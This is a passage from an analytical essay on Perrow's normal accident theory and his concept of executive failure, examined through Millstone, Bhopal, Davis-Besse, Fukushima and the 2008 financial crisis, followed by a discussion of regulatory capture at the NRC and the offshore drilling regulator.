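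Another case in the afterword shows that interests are not always the cause. In 1994, American fighter jets shot down two army helicopters on a peacekeeping mission over northern Iraq, in perfect weather. Scott Snook of the US Military Academy at West Point found that the units flying the jets, the helicopters and the radar aircraft overhead had each departed from the written procedures in small ways that saved time or solved a local problem. Snook called this process "practical drift". The system had run safely for more than three years, but the units' different habits proved deadly in combination. No unit had to put its own interests above safety for this to happen.

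### The 1994 exchange

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a debate about Sagan's book. According to Bourrier, La Porte's contribution, "A Strawman Speaks Up", denied that his group's work competed with Perrow's and suggested that people could regard it as a continuation of the same research. La Porte and Rochlin also wrote a joint reply. Perrow rejected this attempt at reconciliation. He accused the Berkeley researchers of "going native", or getting too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively.

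La Porte had good reason to complain about how others used his group's findings. Readers who treat the group's list of features as a recipe for preventing accidents claim more than the researchers did. Bourrier reports that the researchers chose organizations they already believed to be highly reliable and never meant to test a large sample. Rochlin wrote that "making things work better was not the reason for our being there". He also regretted the name "high reliability organization", because it suggested that a fixed standard had been met, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

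The same choices limit what the Berkeley group established. They showed in detail how people in some hazardous organizations keep daily operations working, which studies of disasters tend to miss. But without a comparison group of less safe organizations, they could not show that redundancy or training explained the safety of the ones they studied. Their standard for success was also very generous. Dulac and colleagues quote Roberts's definition, under which an organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically on the order of tens of thousands of times but did not. An organization could meet this standard and still have frequent accidents, because almost any dangerous activity offers a chance to fail every second.

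Dulac and colleagues also deny that the Berkeley group found an exception to Perrow's theory. Air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so controllers usually have time to correct a mistake, which makes the system loosely coupled. La Porte and Paula Consolini had themselves written that the people in these organizations knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is hard to reconcile with interactive complexity. If this is right, the group's findings help explain why simpler, more loosely coupled systems are safe, as Perrow would expect.

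Sagan's evidence has a different weakness. He looked for close calls in an organization with thousands of weapons and decades of records, so he was bound to find some. His cases show that serious dangers existed despite an apparently excellent safety record, but they cannot show how often such dangers arose or whether an organization with fewer internal conflicts would have had fewer of them.

Perrow's charge of going native is plausible but incomplete. Researchers who need permission to board a warship have a reason to stay on good terms with its officers, and a crew can behave differently when visitors are watching. But Perrow and Sagan relied mainly on documents, whose writers also have interests, as Perrow had learned from the biased marine accident reports in his own research. A study that used both fieldwork and official records would be more convincing than one that used either alone,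 because people are likely to hide some things from visitors and leave others out of the records.

*Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to Perrow in *Human Relations*, notes that he again raised the misuse of bureaucratic power as an explanation for some accidents and insisted that high reliability practices could not prevent normal accidents.

Leveson and colleagues thought the two camps had talked past each other, partly because they confused reliability with safety. People are reliable if they consistently do what their job requires, but the job may be dangerous. Dulac and colleagues pointed out that employees can reliably serve an organization's other goals while making it less safe. The pilots at Volk Field were reliable in this sense when they heard the signal for a Soviet attack and started their engines, as the Air Force had trained them to do.

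## Executive failure and how Perrow tells it from a normal accident

The managers of the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut were also reliable in the sense that they did what their executives wanted. From the late 1980s they cut maintenance, put off repairs and punished workers who complained about safety, because the executives of Northeast Utilities, which owned the station, wanted lower costs. In *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow (2007) wrote that these managers "did not fail; they obeyed". He called the result an *executive failure*, meaning harm that results from executives' knowing choices rather than from honest error or unforeseeable interactions. In 1984 he had denied that the problem lay in individual motives, but by 2007 he thought it sometimes did.

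### Three sources of failure

Executive failure is one of three sources of failure that Perrow distinguishes in the book's last chapter. The most common is *organizational failure*. People misunderstand things or lose interest, departments have different goals, information is never complete, and some jobs require more resources than anyone has. Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed rescuers in this way in 2005, and some also failed to take obvious steps within their power.

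Perrow and Lee Clarke wrote about such failures in a 1996 article, "Prosaic Organizational Failure". Perrow cites it when discussing the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, which could not start up until local officials approved an evacuation plan. Long Island was too narrow and crowded to evacuate, however competent the planners were, and the plant never went into service. Perrow thought that organizations should try to manage themselves better, but he expected this to bring only small improvements.

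*Regulatory failure* means weak rules or weak enforcement, usually for political reasons. Executive failure differs from both because it involves what Perrow called "deliberate, knowing choices" that harm the organization, its customers or its surroundings. He did not mean that executives want a disaster. Those running Millstone ignored warnings from their own experienced staff, but none of them wanted a meltdown.

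Perrow applied the term "executive failure" to governments as well as companies. He believed that President George W. Bush's administration had committed one by dismissing warnings about terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but admitted that this was only his judgment and that nobody could prove it. Making such a case takes a great deal of evidence, and he thought researchers were likely to get it only when executives ended up in court.

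Perrow's definitions are not quite consistent. Earlier in the book, executive failure means that executives knowingly harm their own company. In the last chapter, harm to customers or the environment is enough. The difference matters a great deal for accidents, because a company can sometimes make money for its owners by endangering a town. Under the earlier definition, executives who did this would not have failed. The later definition fits Perrow's concern with the public much better.

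### Millstone

Perrow took his model case from a 2004 study of Northeast Utilities by the economists Paul MacAvoy and Jean Rosenthal. In the mid-1980s the company expected deregulation to bring in cheaper competitors and hired the consulting firm McKinsey to help it prepare. Some nuclear operators lowered their costs by running their plants more efficiently, but Northeast cut maintenance and staff instead. It cut 1,100 jobs and saved nearly $70 million a year at its nuclear plants.

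By 1990, according to an internal memo, the result was record profits, but also plants that were losing qualified people, relying on excessive overtime and failing to carry out required inspections. One of the company's task forces urged it to aim for excellence in engineering rather than lower costs. The competition that was supposed to justify the cuts had still not arrived.

In 1993 a valve at Millstone began to leak, and a proper repair would have closed the plant for two weeks. Workers instead drilled into the valve, injected sealant and hammered the hole shut. The hole kept reopening, and they hammered the spot about thirty times over the following months, until a stud broke and the reactor lost pressure. The NRC concluded that this had risked a meltdown. The next year the company's two top executives received pay increases of 37 per cent. In 1995 NRC officials, unusually, described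 the plant's problems to the company's board, which promised to do better. The next year the board approved a programme to cut costs by 40 per cent over five years.

Eventually all three reactors at Millstone stood idle. In 1999 the company pleaded guilty to 25 felonies and paid a $10 million fine. The two executives had already left, with settlements of $1.6 million and $3 million.

MacAvoy and Rosenthal saw the company's records because they gave expert evidence for ten small utilities that were suing it, so they had worked for one side. But the most damaging documents are the company's own, and its staff wrote many of them years before the lawsuits. MacAvoy and Rosenthal called the case a "strategic failure". Perrow disliked the phrase because executives can choose a bad strategy without knowing what will follow, and these executives knew. He also doubted their claim that the executives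 had betrayed shareholders who cared less about current earnings, pointing out that they gave no evidence that investors felt that way.

### Five questions

Perrow never turned the distinction into a test. His definitions and cases imply one, however, and it can be reconstructed as five questions.

| Question | Executive failure | Organizational failure | Normal accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the people in charge know of the danger? | Yes | Often not | Not of the particular interaction |
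| Did anyone warn them? | Yes | Perhaps, but the warning got lost or they misread it | Not in a form they could use |
| Could they have acted? | Yes | Perhaps, with more skill or resources | Only by redesigning or closing the system |
| Did they gain by not acting? | Usually | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Did unforeseen interaction do most of the causal work? | No | No | Yes |

The first two questions need separate answers because a warning can reach a company without reaching the people who run it. The question about gain is the weakest of the five, since almost every executive gains something from not spending money. A motive is therefore weak evidence unless there is also evidence that the executive knew of the risk. The last question is the most useful for distinguishing a normal accident from other kinds.

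Millstone meets every part of the test for an executive failure though, unusually, there was no catastrophe. The harm was danger to the public and heavy losses for the company.

### Bhopal

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal and killed thousands of people. There had been plenty of warnings. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, list an earlier leak, an evacuation and an investigative journalist's warning. An internal examination also found 50 defects, but the examiners labelled them all "minor".

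The label "minor" makes it hard to say what the executives knew. An executive who read a list of 50 minor defects might honestly have felt reassured, or might have preferred that the list call them minor. Telling which requires knowing who chose the word, who read the list and what the company would have had to do if the defects had been labelled more serious.

Union Carbide's later conduct in the United States is more revealing. Perrow (2011), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that the company's plant at Institute, West Virginia, passed a government safety inspection soon after Bhopal. Nine months later it had a similar accident. The gas was less toxic and the wind was favourable, but about 135 people went to hospital. Union Carbide then promised to store only as much methyl isocyanate as it needed for production, but soon went back to storing huge amounts. Bayer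 later took over the plant, and in 2008 an explosion there killed two workers and threatened to release 4,000 gallons of methyl isocyanate.

After December 1984, everyone at Union Carbide must have known what methyl isocyanate could do to a town. The promise also shows that the company thought it could manage with smaller stocks. So the large stocks at Institute look more like a knowing choice than anything we can establish about Bhopal before the accident, though Perrow does not say how much money the company saved or who made the decision. He had good grounds for denying that Bhopal was a normal accident, but the evidence that it was an executive failure, rather than a terrible organizational one, is less complete.

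### Davis-Besse

In 2001 inspectors found cracks where metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lids of several American reactors. The cracks could leak cooling water containing boric acid, which eats away carbon steel. The NRC asked plants at risk to inspect their lids by the end of the year or justify waiting. One of these plants was Davis-Besse in Ohio, where a relief valve had stuck open eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

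The plant's operator, a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for the next refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says it let the plant run until February 2002 partly because of information the operator had supplied. On 6 March workers found a cavity in the lid, five to seven inches long and four to five inches wide. Perrow writes that the acid had removed seventy pounds of carbon steel and left about half an inch of stainless steel, already bulging, to hold in the cooling water.

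Much of the operator's information was false. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) announces a settlement in which the operator admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* reports that the defendants were also accused of cutting shots of heavy acid deposits from an inspection video. A jury later convicted a former manager, David Geisen, of concealing information and making false statements. He falsely assured the NRC that past inspections were good enough for the plant to keep running, according to prosecutors in the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Convicted for Concealing Information*.

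Some people at Davis-Besse therefore knew they were hiding something. They had been warned, they could have shut the plant down, and the company gained by keeping it open. NBC News' *Nuclear plant owner fined $28 million* reports that investigations by the company and the NRC found that managers had ignored the evidence because they were focused on profits.

But none of the people prosecuted was a top executive. According to *United States v. Geisen* (2010), an appeal court's opinion, Geisen was prosecuted along with a systems engineer and an outside contractor, while another engineer and three other employees made deals to defer prosecution. A member of Congress complained that the authorities had indicted "midlevel staffers". The $28 million penalty was less than two weeks' income for FirstEnergy, which earned $878 million a year. Perrow thought executive failure had probably played a large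 part, but he conceded that he had no conclusive evidence that top management knew about the lid's condition and blocked repairs.

Perrow was also too quick to make a hero of Andrew Siemaszko, the systems engineer. In Perrow's version, Siemaszko tried to clean the lid in 2000, found the next day that managers had removed his scaffolding, and later lost his job for refusing to sign off on faulty pumps. Perrow relied heavily on Siemaszko's own account and treated him as a whistle-blower whom the NRC was persecuting. World Nuclear News' *Siemaszko found guilty in Davis-Besse case* reports that a court later convicted him. Siemaszko's account and the verdict could both be partly right, since an engineer might press for repairs one year and help hide the fact that they weren't done the next.

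Davis-Besse shows a gap in the five questions. Employees who know that their superiors want a plant to keep running may lie without being ordered to, and executives who never ask about the lid can truthfully say that nobody told them. If executive failure requires knowledge, executives have a reason to stay ignorant. A fairer first question would be whether the people in charge knew of the danger or had arranged not to find out. But deliberate ignorance is even harder to prove than knowledge, and Perrow's definition does not clearly cover it.

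The corrosion was a slow and well-known process, not the result of unforeseen interaction. Such interaction might have mattered a great deal if the lid had burst. The operator had promised to assign a worker to turn on a safety system in an emergency, but Perrow thought debris from the rupture would have blocked the pumps' screens and made the system useless. An NRC official quoted in EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* believed that the plant's safety systems would have averted a disaster "if functioning properly". The two views do not quite contradict each other, because Perrow thought the systems would probably not have functioned properly.

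### Fukushima

In December 2011, Perrow called Fukushima a commonplace, even "prosaic", disaster. Almost a year later, the utility TEPCO admitted that it had ignored warnings, evaded regulations, trained workers poorly and been unprepared for an emergency. Perrow concluded that the company "did not play safe".

TEPCO's admission is better evidence about the warnings than outside critics could provide, but it is less useful for establishing who knew about them. A company can ignore a warning because its chief executive decided to save money, or because a department filed the warning and forgot it. The admission also came 20 months after the accident, when TEPCO had a reason to confess to faults it could promise to correct.

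TEPCO could, for instance, have built a higher sea wall or moved its emergency generators to higher ground. But that meant spending money on a danger that might not appear for decades, so the company gained by waiting. Reason would expect even managers who were not greedy to wait.

The last question is more awkward for Perrow than he admitted. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the generators meant to keep the reactors cool when outside power failed. In *The Next Catastrophe* he had called this kind of arrangement a "spatial dependency", in which several systems fail together because they share a site or a source of power. He noted that losing power could shut down both a reactor and the cooling for its spent fuel, and that emergency generators often fail. He published this four years before the accident, so the interaction was foreseeable.

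The systems were still very tightly coupled. If the generators had been well protected and somewhere else, ignoring the same warnings might have led to a flooded and badly damaged power station but no meltdown. Perrow wrote that complexity and coupling "aided" the accident without causing it. It seems more accurate to say that the disaster needed both the coupling and the decision to ignore the warnings.

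### The financial crisis of 2008

The financial crisis is a much harder case because it involved hundreds of firms and nobody agrees which of them should count as the system. Before 2008, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who could not afford them. Banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them around the world. Firms such as the insurer AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if borrowers default. House prices fell, borrowers defaulted, and large firms collapsed or needed rescuing.

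The mortgage meltdown looks a lot like a normal accident. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (Palmer and Maher, 2010) treats the unusually high rate of defaults as a component failure. In a complex and tightly coupled financial system, that failure set off interactions that financial elites and government officials were badly equipped to control. Palmer and Maher also discuss wrongdoing, and they expected powerful interests to resist the simpler, more loosely coupled system they recommended.

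Others adapted Perrow's theory. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* describes the crisis as a systems accident in which innovations, rather than failures, interacted. Some people invented the subprime mortgage, others found new ways to lend, and all were doing what the industry rewarded. *The Global Crisis of 2007-2009* recommends letting American finance stay complex but making it much less tightly coupled, so that the country could keep its innovations and avoid another such accident.

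Other writers blame shared beliefs. Miller's *Intellectual hazard* argues that biases distort thinking inside complex organizations, and applies this to banks, rating agencies and regulators. On this view, the people in charge fooled themselves, much as NASA's engineers did in Vaughan's account of *Challenger*.

Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, rejected both kinds of explanation, including the one that used his own theory. He argued that key people knew they were exposing their firms, their clients and society to great risks. He agreed that ideologies affected many people in finance, but said that elites had crafted these ideologies to serve themselves. In 2012 he listed the warnings these elites had ignored from risk assessors inside the firms, government agencies, investors such as Warren Buffett, and thousands of articles. He added that Goldman Sachs knew enough to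 bet against loans it was selling to its own clients.

Perrow described his evidence as anecdotal, and much of it shows only that warnings were available. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, took sworn testimony from the executives. Thomas Stanton, a member of its staff, compared four large firms that withstood the crisis with eight that failed and described the results in The American Interest.

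Some of what he found supports Perrow. In 2005, Freddie Mac, a huge mortgage company, greatly increased its risks, and its chief executive fired the chief risk officer. The head of the investment bank Lehman Brothers sidelined his chief risk officer in 2007. The unsuccessful firms "pointedly disregarded" what their risk officers told them. Two such cases at firms that then collapsed are at least suspicious, though the executives may have had other reasons.

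At AIG, by contrast, the chief executive may not have known the danger. Martin Sullivan testified that he had not realized how much risk the company's London subsidiary was taking on, although the exposure reached $78 billion by 2007. He received regular reports on the business, but nothing in them had worried him. An executive facing investigators benefits from having been ignorant, so his word alone does not settle the matter. But Stanton found that many failed firms had poor information systems, which is a prosaic organizational failure. At Citigroup, for example, one part of the company could be getting out of a troubled market while another was getting further in.

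The evidence about Goldman Sachs, one of the four firms that survived, is also limited. Goldman's bets show that a well-informed bank could foresee trouble, but not that the people running Lehman or AIG did. The harm fell mainly on Goldman's clients and other outsiders, so Goldman might be an executive failure under Perrow's later definition, but hardly under the earlier one.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing an executive's knowledge of a risk with an expectation that the disaster will happen. Suppose the head of a bank believes there is a 10 per cent chance each year that house prices will fall far enough to ruin it. There is still a 59 per cent chance of getting through five years without such a fall, so the executive can know the risk and still expect to be fine and collect five large bonuses.

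Warnings can show that executives knew of a risk, but not that they expected the loss. Better evidence of that would be that they sold their own shares, moved their savings or quietly reduced the firm's exposure while telling everyone else to buy. An executive whose fortune stayed in the company's shares until they were worthless probably did not expect the collapse. Perrow's argument does not require proof that executives expected the loss, because his definition requires only that they knowingly take the risk. His phrase "fully aware that this could harm" their firms fits this weaker claim.

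Stanton's comparison is a better way to judge them. Officials of failed firms complained that nobody could have foreseen house prices falling by 30 to 40 per cent. He replied that the successful firms had not foreseen it either. They had kept strong balance sheets, avoided risky products or noticed early signs of trouble. Executives did not need to predict the crash to know that a firm with little capital would not survive one.

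This comparison also creates a problem for explanations based on shared beliefs or on the structure of finance. All twelve firms worked in the same complex, tightly coupled system, and their executives presumably read the same newspapers and heard the same theories about markets, yet four firms survived. Twelve firms are too few to prove much, and someone who already knows which ones failed can easily find faults in their management. Still, the difference in outcomes suggests executives had real choices.

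Still, the reasons Lehman failed may not explain why the whole economy suffered. In a loosely coupled system, a reckless bank would have gone bankrupt largely alone. Executives at each firm might have known their own risks without being able to see how a dozen firms' risks would combine, just as nobody at Zeebrugge could see how the risks there would combine. Most likely, executives made many firms fragile knowingly and others through ordinary incompetence, and tight coupling brought the firms down together. Perrow was right that the crisis was not purely a normal accident, but his claim that the elite was fully informed goes beyond the testimony.

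### Can hindsight make every disaster an executive failure?

Marcus and Nichols note that lawyers for the victims of an accident "invariably" find a smoking gun, a warning that somebody did not fully acknowledge. This is hardly surprising, because large organizations receive so many warnings. A company that gets 300 safety warnings a year and acts properly on nine out of ten will have neglected 300 after a decade, and an investigator who knows how the accident happened can probably find one that fits it.

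Perrow knew about this problem. He had used it in 1981 to excuse the engineers' mislaid memo before Three Mile Island, and in 2011 he wrote that "almost anything can be declared the cause of an accident". In *The Next Catastrophe* he defended the NRC's long lists of petty rules by arguing that people often do not know which problems are trivial until an accident happens. The streaks of acid on the lid at Davis-Besse had looked trivial to some inspectors. But this argument also protects executives, because if inspectors could not tell which signs mattered, perhaps executives could not either.

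A warning can also fail without anyone deciding to ignore it. *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes three ways this happens. People read a signal as consistent with what they already believe, or notice it and do nothing, or each hold a piece of the information while nobody sees the whole. The article uses the energy company Enron as an example of the first, a kind of self-deception, whereas Perrow sees deliberate harm there and cites Enron as one of the few cases where a court produced the evidence for executive failure.

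The best protection against hindsight is evidence of how people behaved before they knew the outcome. Geisen misled the NRC in the autumn of 2001, months before anyone found the hole. People do not usually conceal things they think are harmless, so there is no need to judge whether the acid deposits should have looked alarming at the time. Firing an employee for raising an alarm is somewhat weaker evidence, since employers have other reasons to fire people, and an unread memo is much weaker still.

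Millstone is a good case for the same reason. The company's own staff described the effects of the cuts while they were happening, and no disaster followed to make earlier warnings look prophetic. The hindsight objection applies more strongly to Fukushima and Bhopal, although TEPCO's admission helps answer it for Fukushima.

### What is left for complexity to explain

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (1999) objected in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too vague to show which accidents belong there, and that it is of little use to policymakers. He also thought that adding interest groups and power replaced the theory rather than expanding it.

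Perrow's own verdicts support Hopkins on the first point. By 2012 he had added Fukushima and BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico to the disasters he blamed on management, which leaves few famous disasters for the original theory to explain. Hopkins was largely right about power, too. A theory in which everyone tries hard to be safe implies different causes and remedies from one in which executives knowingly take risks. Perrow seems to have accepted this in practice when he gave executive failure its own name and category. It is reasonable to have two theories if there are two kinds of accident, but then there has to be a way to tell which kind an accident is.

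In 2001 Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island was a management failure. This argument has considerable merit. Marcus and Nichols call the accident an exact replica of events at plants in Ohio and Switzerland, and they list the utility's poor earnings among the conditions that preceded it. The economist John Kay defended Perrow against such criticism. He argued that inquiries always find a component that should not have failed and something the staff could have done, but that this misses the point because the next accident will be different.

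Two smaller accidents like Three Mile Island had already happened, which weakens Kay's reply. But Hopkins's phrase "management failure" covers both organizational failure and executive failure, which the five questions help to separate. The manufacturer's warning had not reached the operators, and Perrow's account gives no evidence that the plant's executives read it and decided to take the risk. Interacting faults then confused everyone. On this evidence, the accident combined organizational failure with complex interaction, but was not an executive failure.

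In his chapter on the financial crisis, Perrow wrote that complexity and coupling "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive". This is a large concession, since his original theory was about causes. But even if most disasters come from bad management of one kind or another, the theory is still useful because it explains why misconduct goes unnoticed and why its effects spread.

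Millstone is an example of how complexity can hide misconduct. For about twenty years, staff routinely moved all the spent fuel out of a reactor at once, instead of a third at a time, without letting it cool long enough. They worked so fast that the heat sometimes melted their shoes. Nobody had checked whether the storage pool's cooling system could handle the load. The NRC's resident inspectors knew about the practice but did not understand the plant's design well enough to realize that it broke the terms of the plant's licence, so the executives hardly needed to deceive them.

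Perrow held that executive failures are inevitable and that a society should therefore limit the damage any one of them can do. In a small plant, an executive who ignores a warning can harm fewer people. Perrow was pessimistic about removing such executives, because a company's board in effect appoints its own members, and workers and neighbours get no vote. The main defence would have to be regulation, followed by lawsuits when companies break the rules.

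Lewis Branscomb was not persuaded by the book, which he reviewed in *Risky business* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2007). He argued that well-run firms already make preventing industrial disasters a high priority, because a disaster can threaten their revenue and even their survival. This is probably true of many firms, but it was not true of Northeast Utilities, which lost its power stations while its two top executives left with millions of dollars. Branscomb's other objection is harder to answer. He asked, in effect, who would make the plants smaller if executives have the wrong priorities and governments will not regulate them.

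## Concentrated ownership and captured regulators

Perrow thought governments often fail to regulate dangerous industries because some companies have grown powerful enough to stop them. In *The Next Catastrophe*, he argued that when a few large companies take over an industry, they make the worst possible accident bigger and gain the means to resist rules that would limit the damage.

### Three kinds of concentration

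Perrow traced society's vulnerability to concentrations of energy, people and power. He used "energy" to mean explosive, toxic and flammable materials, and dams. The concentrations are most dangerous when they coincide. A railway tank car can carry 90 tons of chlorine, which threatens far more people in a city than in open country. Perrow's estimates of the number threatened in a city range from a million in a column for Communications of the ACM to as many as seven million in the book.

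Perrow thought economic and political power made the other concentrations worse, because powerful companies can get governments to relax rules and can then keep more hazardous material near where people live. He used airlines as a minor example. Deregulation at first brought more airlines and lower fares, but from the 1990s the government enforced competition law less strictly and the industry consolidated. The remaining airlines sent passengers through a few large hubs, so one computer breakdown could paralyse whole regions. But commercial flying is still very safe, so in this case concentration has mostly caused delays.

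The electricity grid is a better example. In 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and set off a blackout across the north-east. Perrow blamed consolidation after deregulation, which had increased long-distance transmission and weakened the local control that used to require maintenance.

### How market share becomes influence

Mergers can make it profitable for a single firm to lobby against a safety rule. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $100 million a year, and a lobbying campaign costing $10 million a year would defeat it. With twenty equal firms, each would save only $5 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. If mergers left four equal firms, each would save $25 million and could profitably pay for the whole campaign.

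There is some evidence that companies behave this way. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, found that mergers were followed by large and lasting increases in lobbying by individual firms and trade associations. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker. But companies lobby about taxes and trade as well as safety, so this supports only the first step of Perrow's argument.

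Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, studied how companies' political spending related to inspections at 63 privately operated American nuclear plants. They proposed that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. A regulator who expects a hard fight may leave the company alone. They found strong evidence that larger political donors complied less with the rules, yet the NRC monitored them less. Monitoring could fall in this way without bribery or even sympathy for the industry. The study measured inspections and compliance, so it does not show that the donors' plants had more accidents.

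Companies also pay attention to who appoints regulators. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* examines American electric utilities' donations to state politicians from 1999 to 2010. When other groups opposed the utilities in regulatory hearings, the utilities gave more to the politicians who oversaw the regulators, especially when the regulators were close to reappointment.

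A regulator may also hope to work for the industry. POGO, an American watchdog group, reports that NRC commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield voted on two matters that could have benefited three companies while he was discussing jobs with them. He ignored advice from the agency's lawyer and later joined one of the companies.

But politicians can have other reasons for choosing regulators. *The past and future of nuclear regulation* (von Hippel, 2019) describes how Senator Harry Reid got Gregory Jaczko a seat on the NRC and later forced him out. Reid wanted to give a full term to another critic of a planned nuclear waste site in his home state of Nevada.

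### A senator's threat to the nuclear regulator

Perrow's best example of this kind of pressure involves Pete Domenici, a senator who received large campaign donations from the nuclear industry. According to Perrow, the NRC sharply increased its inspections after some embarrassing near misses, but reduced them after Domenici threatened to halve its budget if it didn't.

Documents from 1998 describe a smaller threat. In *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Jackson (1998) protested that a Senate proposal would remove over 700 of the agency's 2,934 staff, including nearly 40 per cent of those responsible for reactor safety. In his memoir, which von Hippel cites, Domenici says he threatened to cut the budget by a third.

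The actual cut was much smaller still. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) wrote to Domenici that July that it expected to lose about 170 posts and at least $17.8 million (less than 4 per cent) of the $488.6 million it had requested. But it also said it was already cutting back reactor inspection and oversight in response to Congress's concerns. Perrow exaggerated the threatened cut, but he was right that the threat weakened oversight.

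It is less clear that safety suffered. Jackson admitted that the agency's work needed improvement, and in 2000 the NRC adopted a new oversight system. Lochbaum (2017), in *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, called it "far superior" to the previous one. But according to a statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, inspectors had given Davis-Besse the best rating in every category until workers found the hole in its reactor lid.

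Von Hippel adds that Domenici's threat led the NRC to weigh the cost of each safety upgrade against the accident losses it would probably prevent. This method can be sensible, but its results depend heavily on the estimates. After Fukushima, NRC staff recommended filters, costing $15 million to $20 million per reactor, that would remove radioactivity from gas vented in an emergency. The industry opposed the filters, and the commissioners voted against requiring them.

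The staff had estimated that a release on Fukushima's scale would cause an average of $2 billion in damage outside the plant. Japan's official estimate for Fukushima itself was about $125 billion. A $20 million filter that prevented all of this damage would be worth buying at the lower figure only if the chance of such a release during the reactor's remaining life were above 1 in 100. At the higher figure, a chance of about 1 in 6,000 would be enough. Fukushima may have cost more than a typical American accident would, but a regulator who starts from a low damage estimate can reject a useful safeguard without breaking any rules.

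The Domenici episode also creates a problem for Perrow's emphasis on market share, because an industry can evidently have a lot of influence without a few companies owning most of it. Jackson noted that more than 40 utilities owned America's reactors at the time, while a single public utility ran those in France. The American owners could still act together through their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. *Near Death*, a presentation by the NRC's historian, Wellock, shows that the institute put forward its own proposal for the new oversight system in July 1998.

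### Incompetence at Institute, West Virginia

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. Perrow did not attribute every regulatory failure to capture. He called Union Carbide's plant at Institute his favourite example of regulatory *incompetence*, because inspectors saw what they expected to see. OSHA approved the plant soon after Bhopal, when people were saying that such a disaster could not happen in the United States. After a leak there nine months later, OSHA found "an accident waiting to happen", cited the company for numerous violations and imposed what Perrow considered a trivial fine.

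Hindsight may explain some of the change. To show that the first inspection was incompetent, one would need to know whether the inspectors looked at the same equipment both times.

OSHA's later failure is harder to excuse. It apparently did not notice when Union Carbide broke its promise to keep only small stocks of methyl isocyanate, and inspectors don't need hindsight to check how much of a chemical is in a tank. But this doesn't show that the company had influenced them. Perrow himself wanted strong evidence before anyone called a whole system of regulation a failure.

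### Was the offshore regulator captured or overstretched?

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, looks like a much clearer case of capture. Its dealings with the oil industry involved bribery, excessive gifts, drug use and sexual misconduct. In April 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* rig caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled.

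Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, points out that most observers asked why the industry had captured the MMS but gave less thought to how fully it had done so or how much this contributed to the spill. The scandal would help explain the spill only if the misconduct had affected how the agency supervised the well.

Carrigan describes two popular explanations for the agency's failure. One is that its missions conflicted, because it both policed safety and collected government revenue from oil. The other is that it worked too collaboratively with the companies. Either problem could have arisen without officials taking bribes.

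The MMS may also have been overstretched. The National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023) reports that companies moved into deep water much faster than anyone could develop standards or regulations for it. The MMS and its successor, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), long relied on engineers who checked equipment against detailed rules and could miss bad management when the equipment passed.

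More staff and training should help an overstretched regulator, but might do little to fix a captured one. The two problems can occur together, because an industry with allies in Congress can keep its regulator short of money, and then even honest inspectors will miss things. Finding out whether this happened at the MMS would require tracing who opposed giving it more staff and why.

### Offshore incentives since the blowout

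After the spill, the government required offshore operators to have safety management systems, under which each company identifies its own hazards and decides how to control them. The National Academies thought this approach suited offshore drilling, where hazards vary by site, and could address the kinds of management failures that led to the blowout. But they found that the approach sometimes conflicts with incentives created by other rules.

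Fear of lawsuits is one source of conflict. Companies that have followed detailed equipment rules have a strong defence in court, so they may concentrate on compliance even when they could do more for safety. They are also reluctant to share reports of near misses that someone might use against them. The government set up a confidential reporting scheme, but the scheme took more than a decade to recruit companies responsible for 90 per cent of offshore production. It hides each company's identity from BSEE, which therefore cannot discuss a near miss with the company that had it. Participation is much higher in the schemes for reporting safety equipment failures, because rules made in 2016 require it.

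The threat of paying for a disaster may not be enough to make executives careful. Operators have unlimited liability for cleaning up oil, but the law caps their liability for other damage at about $133 million. The National Academies warned that some executives may think this cap, insurance or bankruptcy will protect them. BP's estimate that the Deepwater Horizon spill will cost it $67 billion, including penalties and settlements, should worry them, although a small company can't lose more than it has.

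Contractors are another weak point, as Perrow had argued about chemical plants. They do at least 80 per cent of the work offshore, including the most hazardous drilling, but BSEE has authority mainly over the companies that hold the leases.

BSEE is also supposed to do two jobs that are hard to combine. It punishes companies for breaking rules, but safety management systems work best when regulators and companies trust each other enough to discuss problems. Critics had blamed the MMS for being too collaborative, and to avoid the same problem BSEE needs to know enough to challenge what companies tell it. BSEE was trying to recruit people with broader skills, but an earlier National Academies review found that it had shown "limited ability" to adapt.

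### Smaller targets and smaller firms

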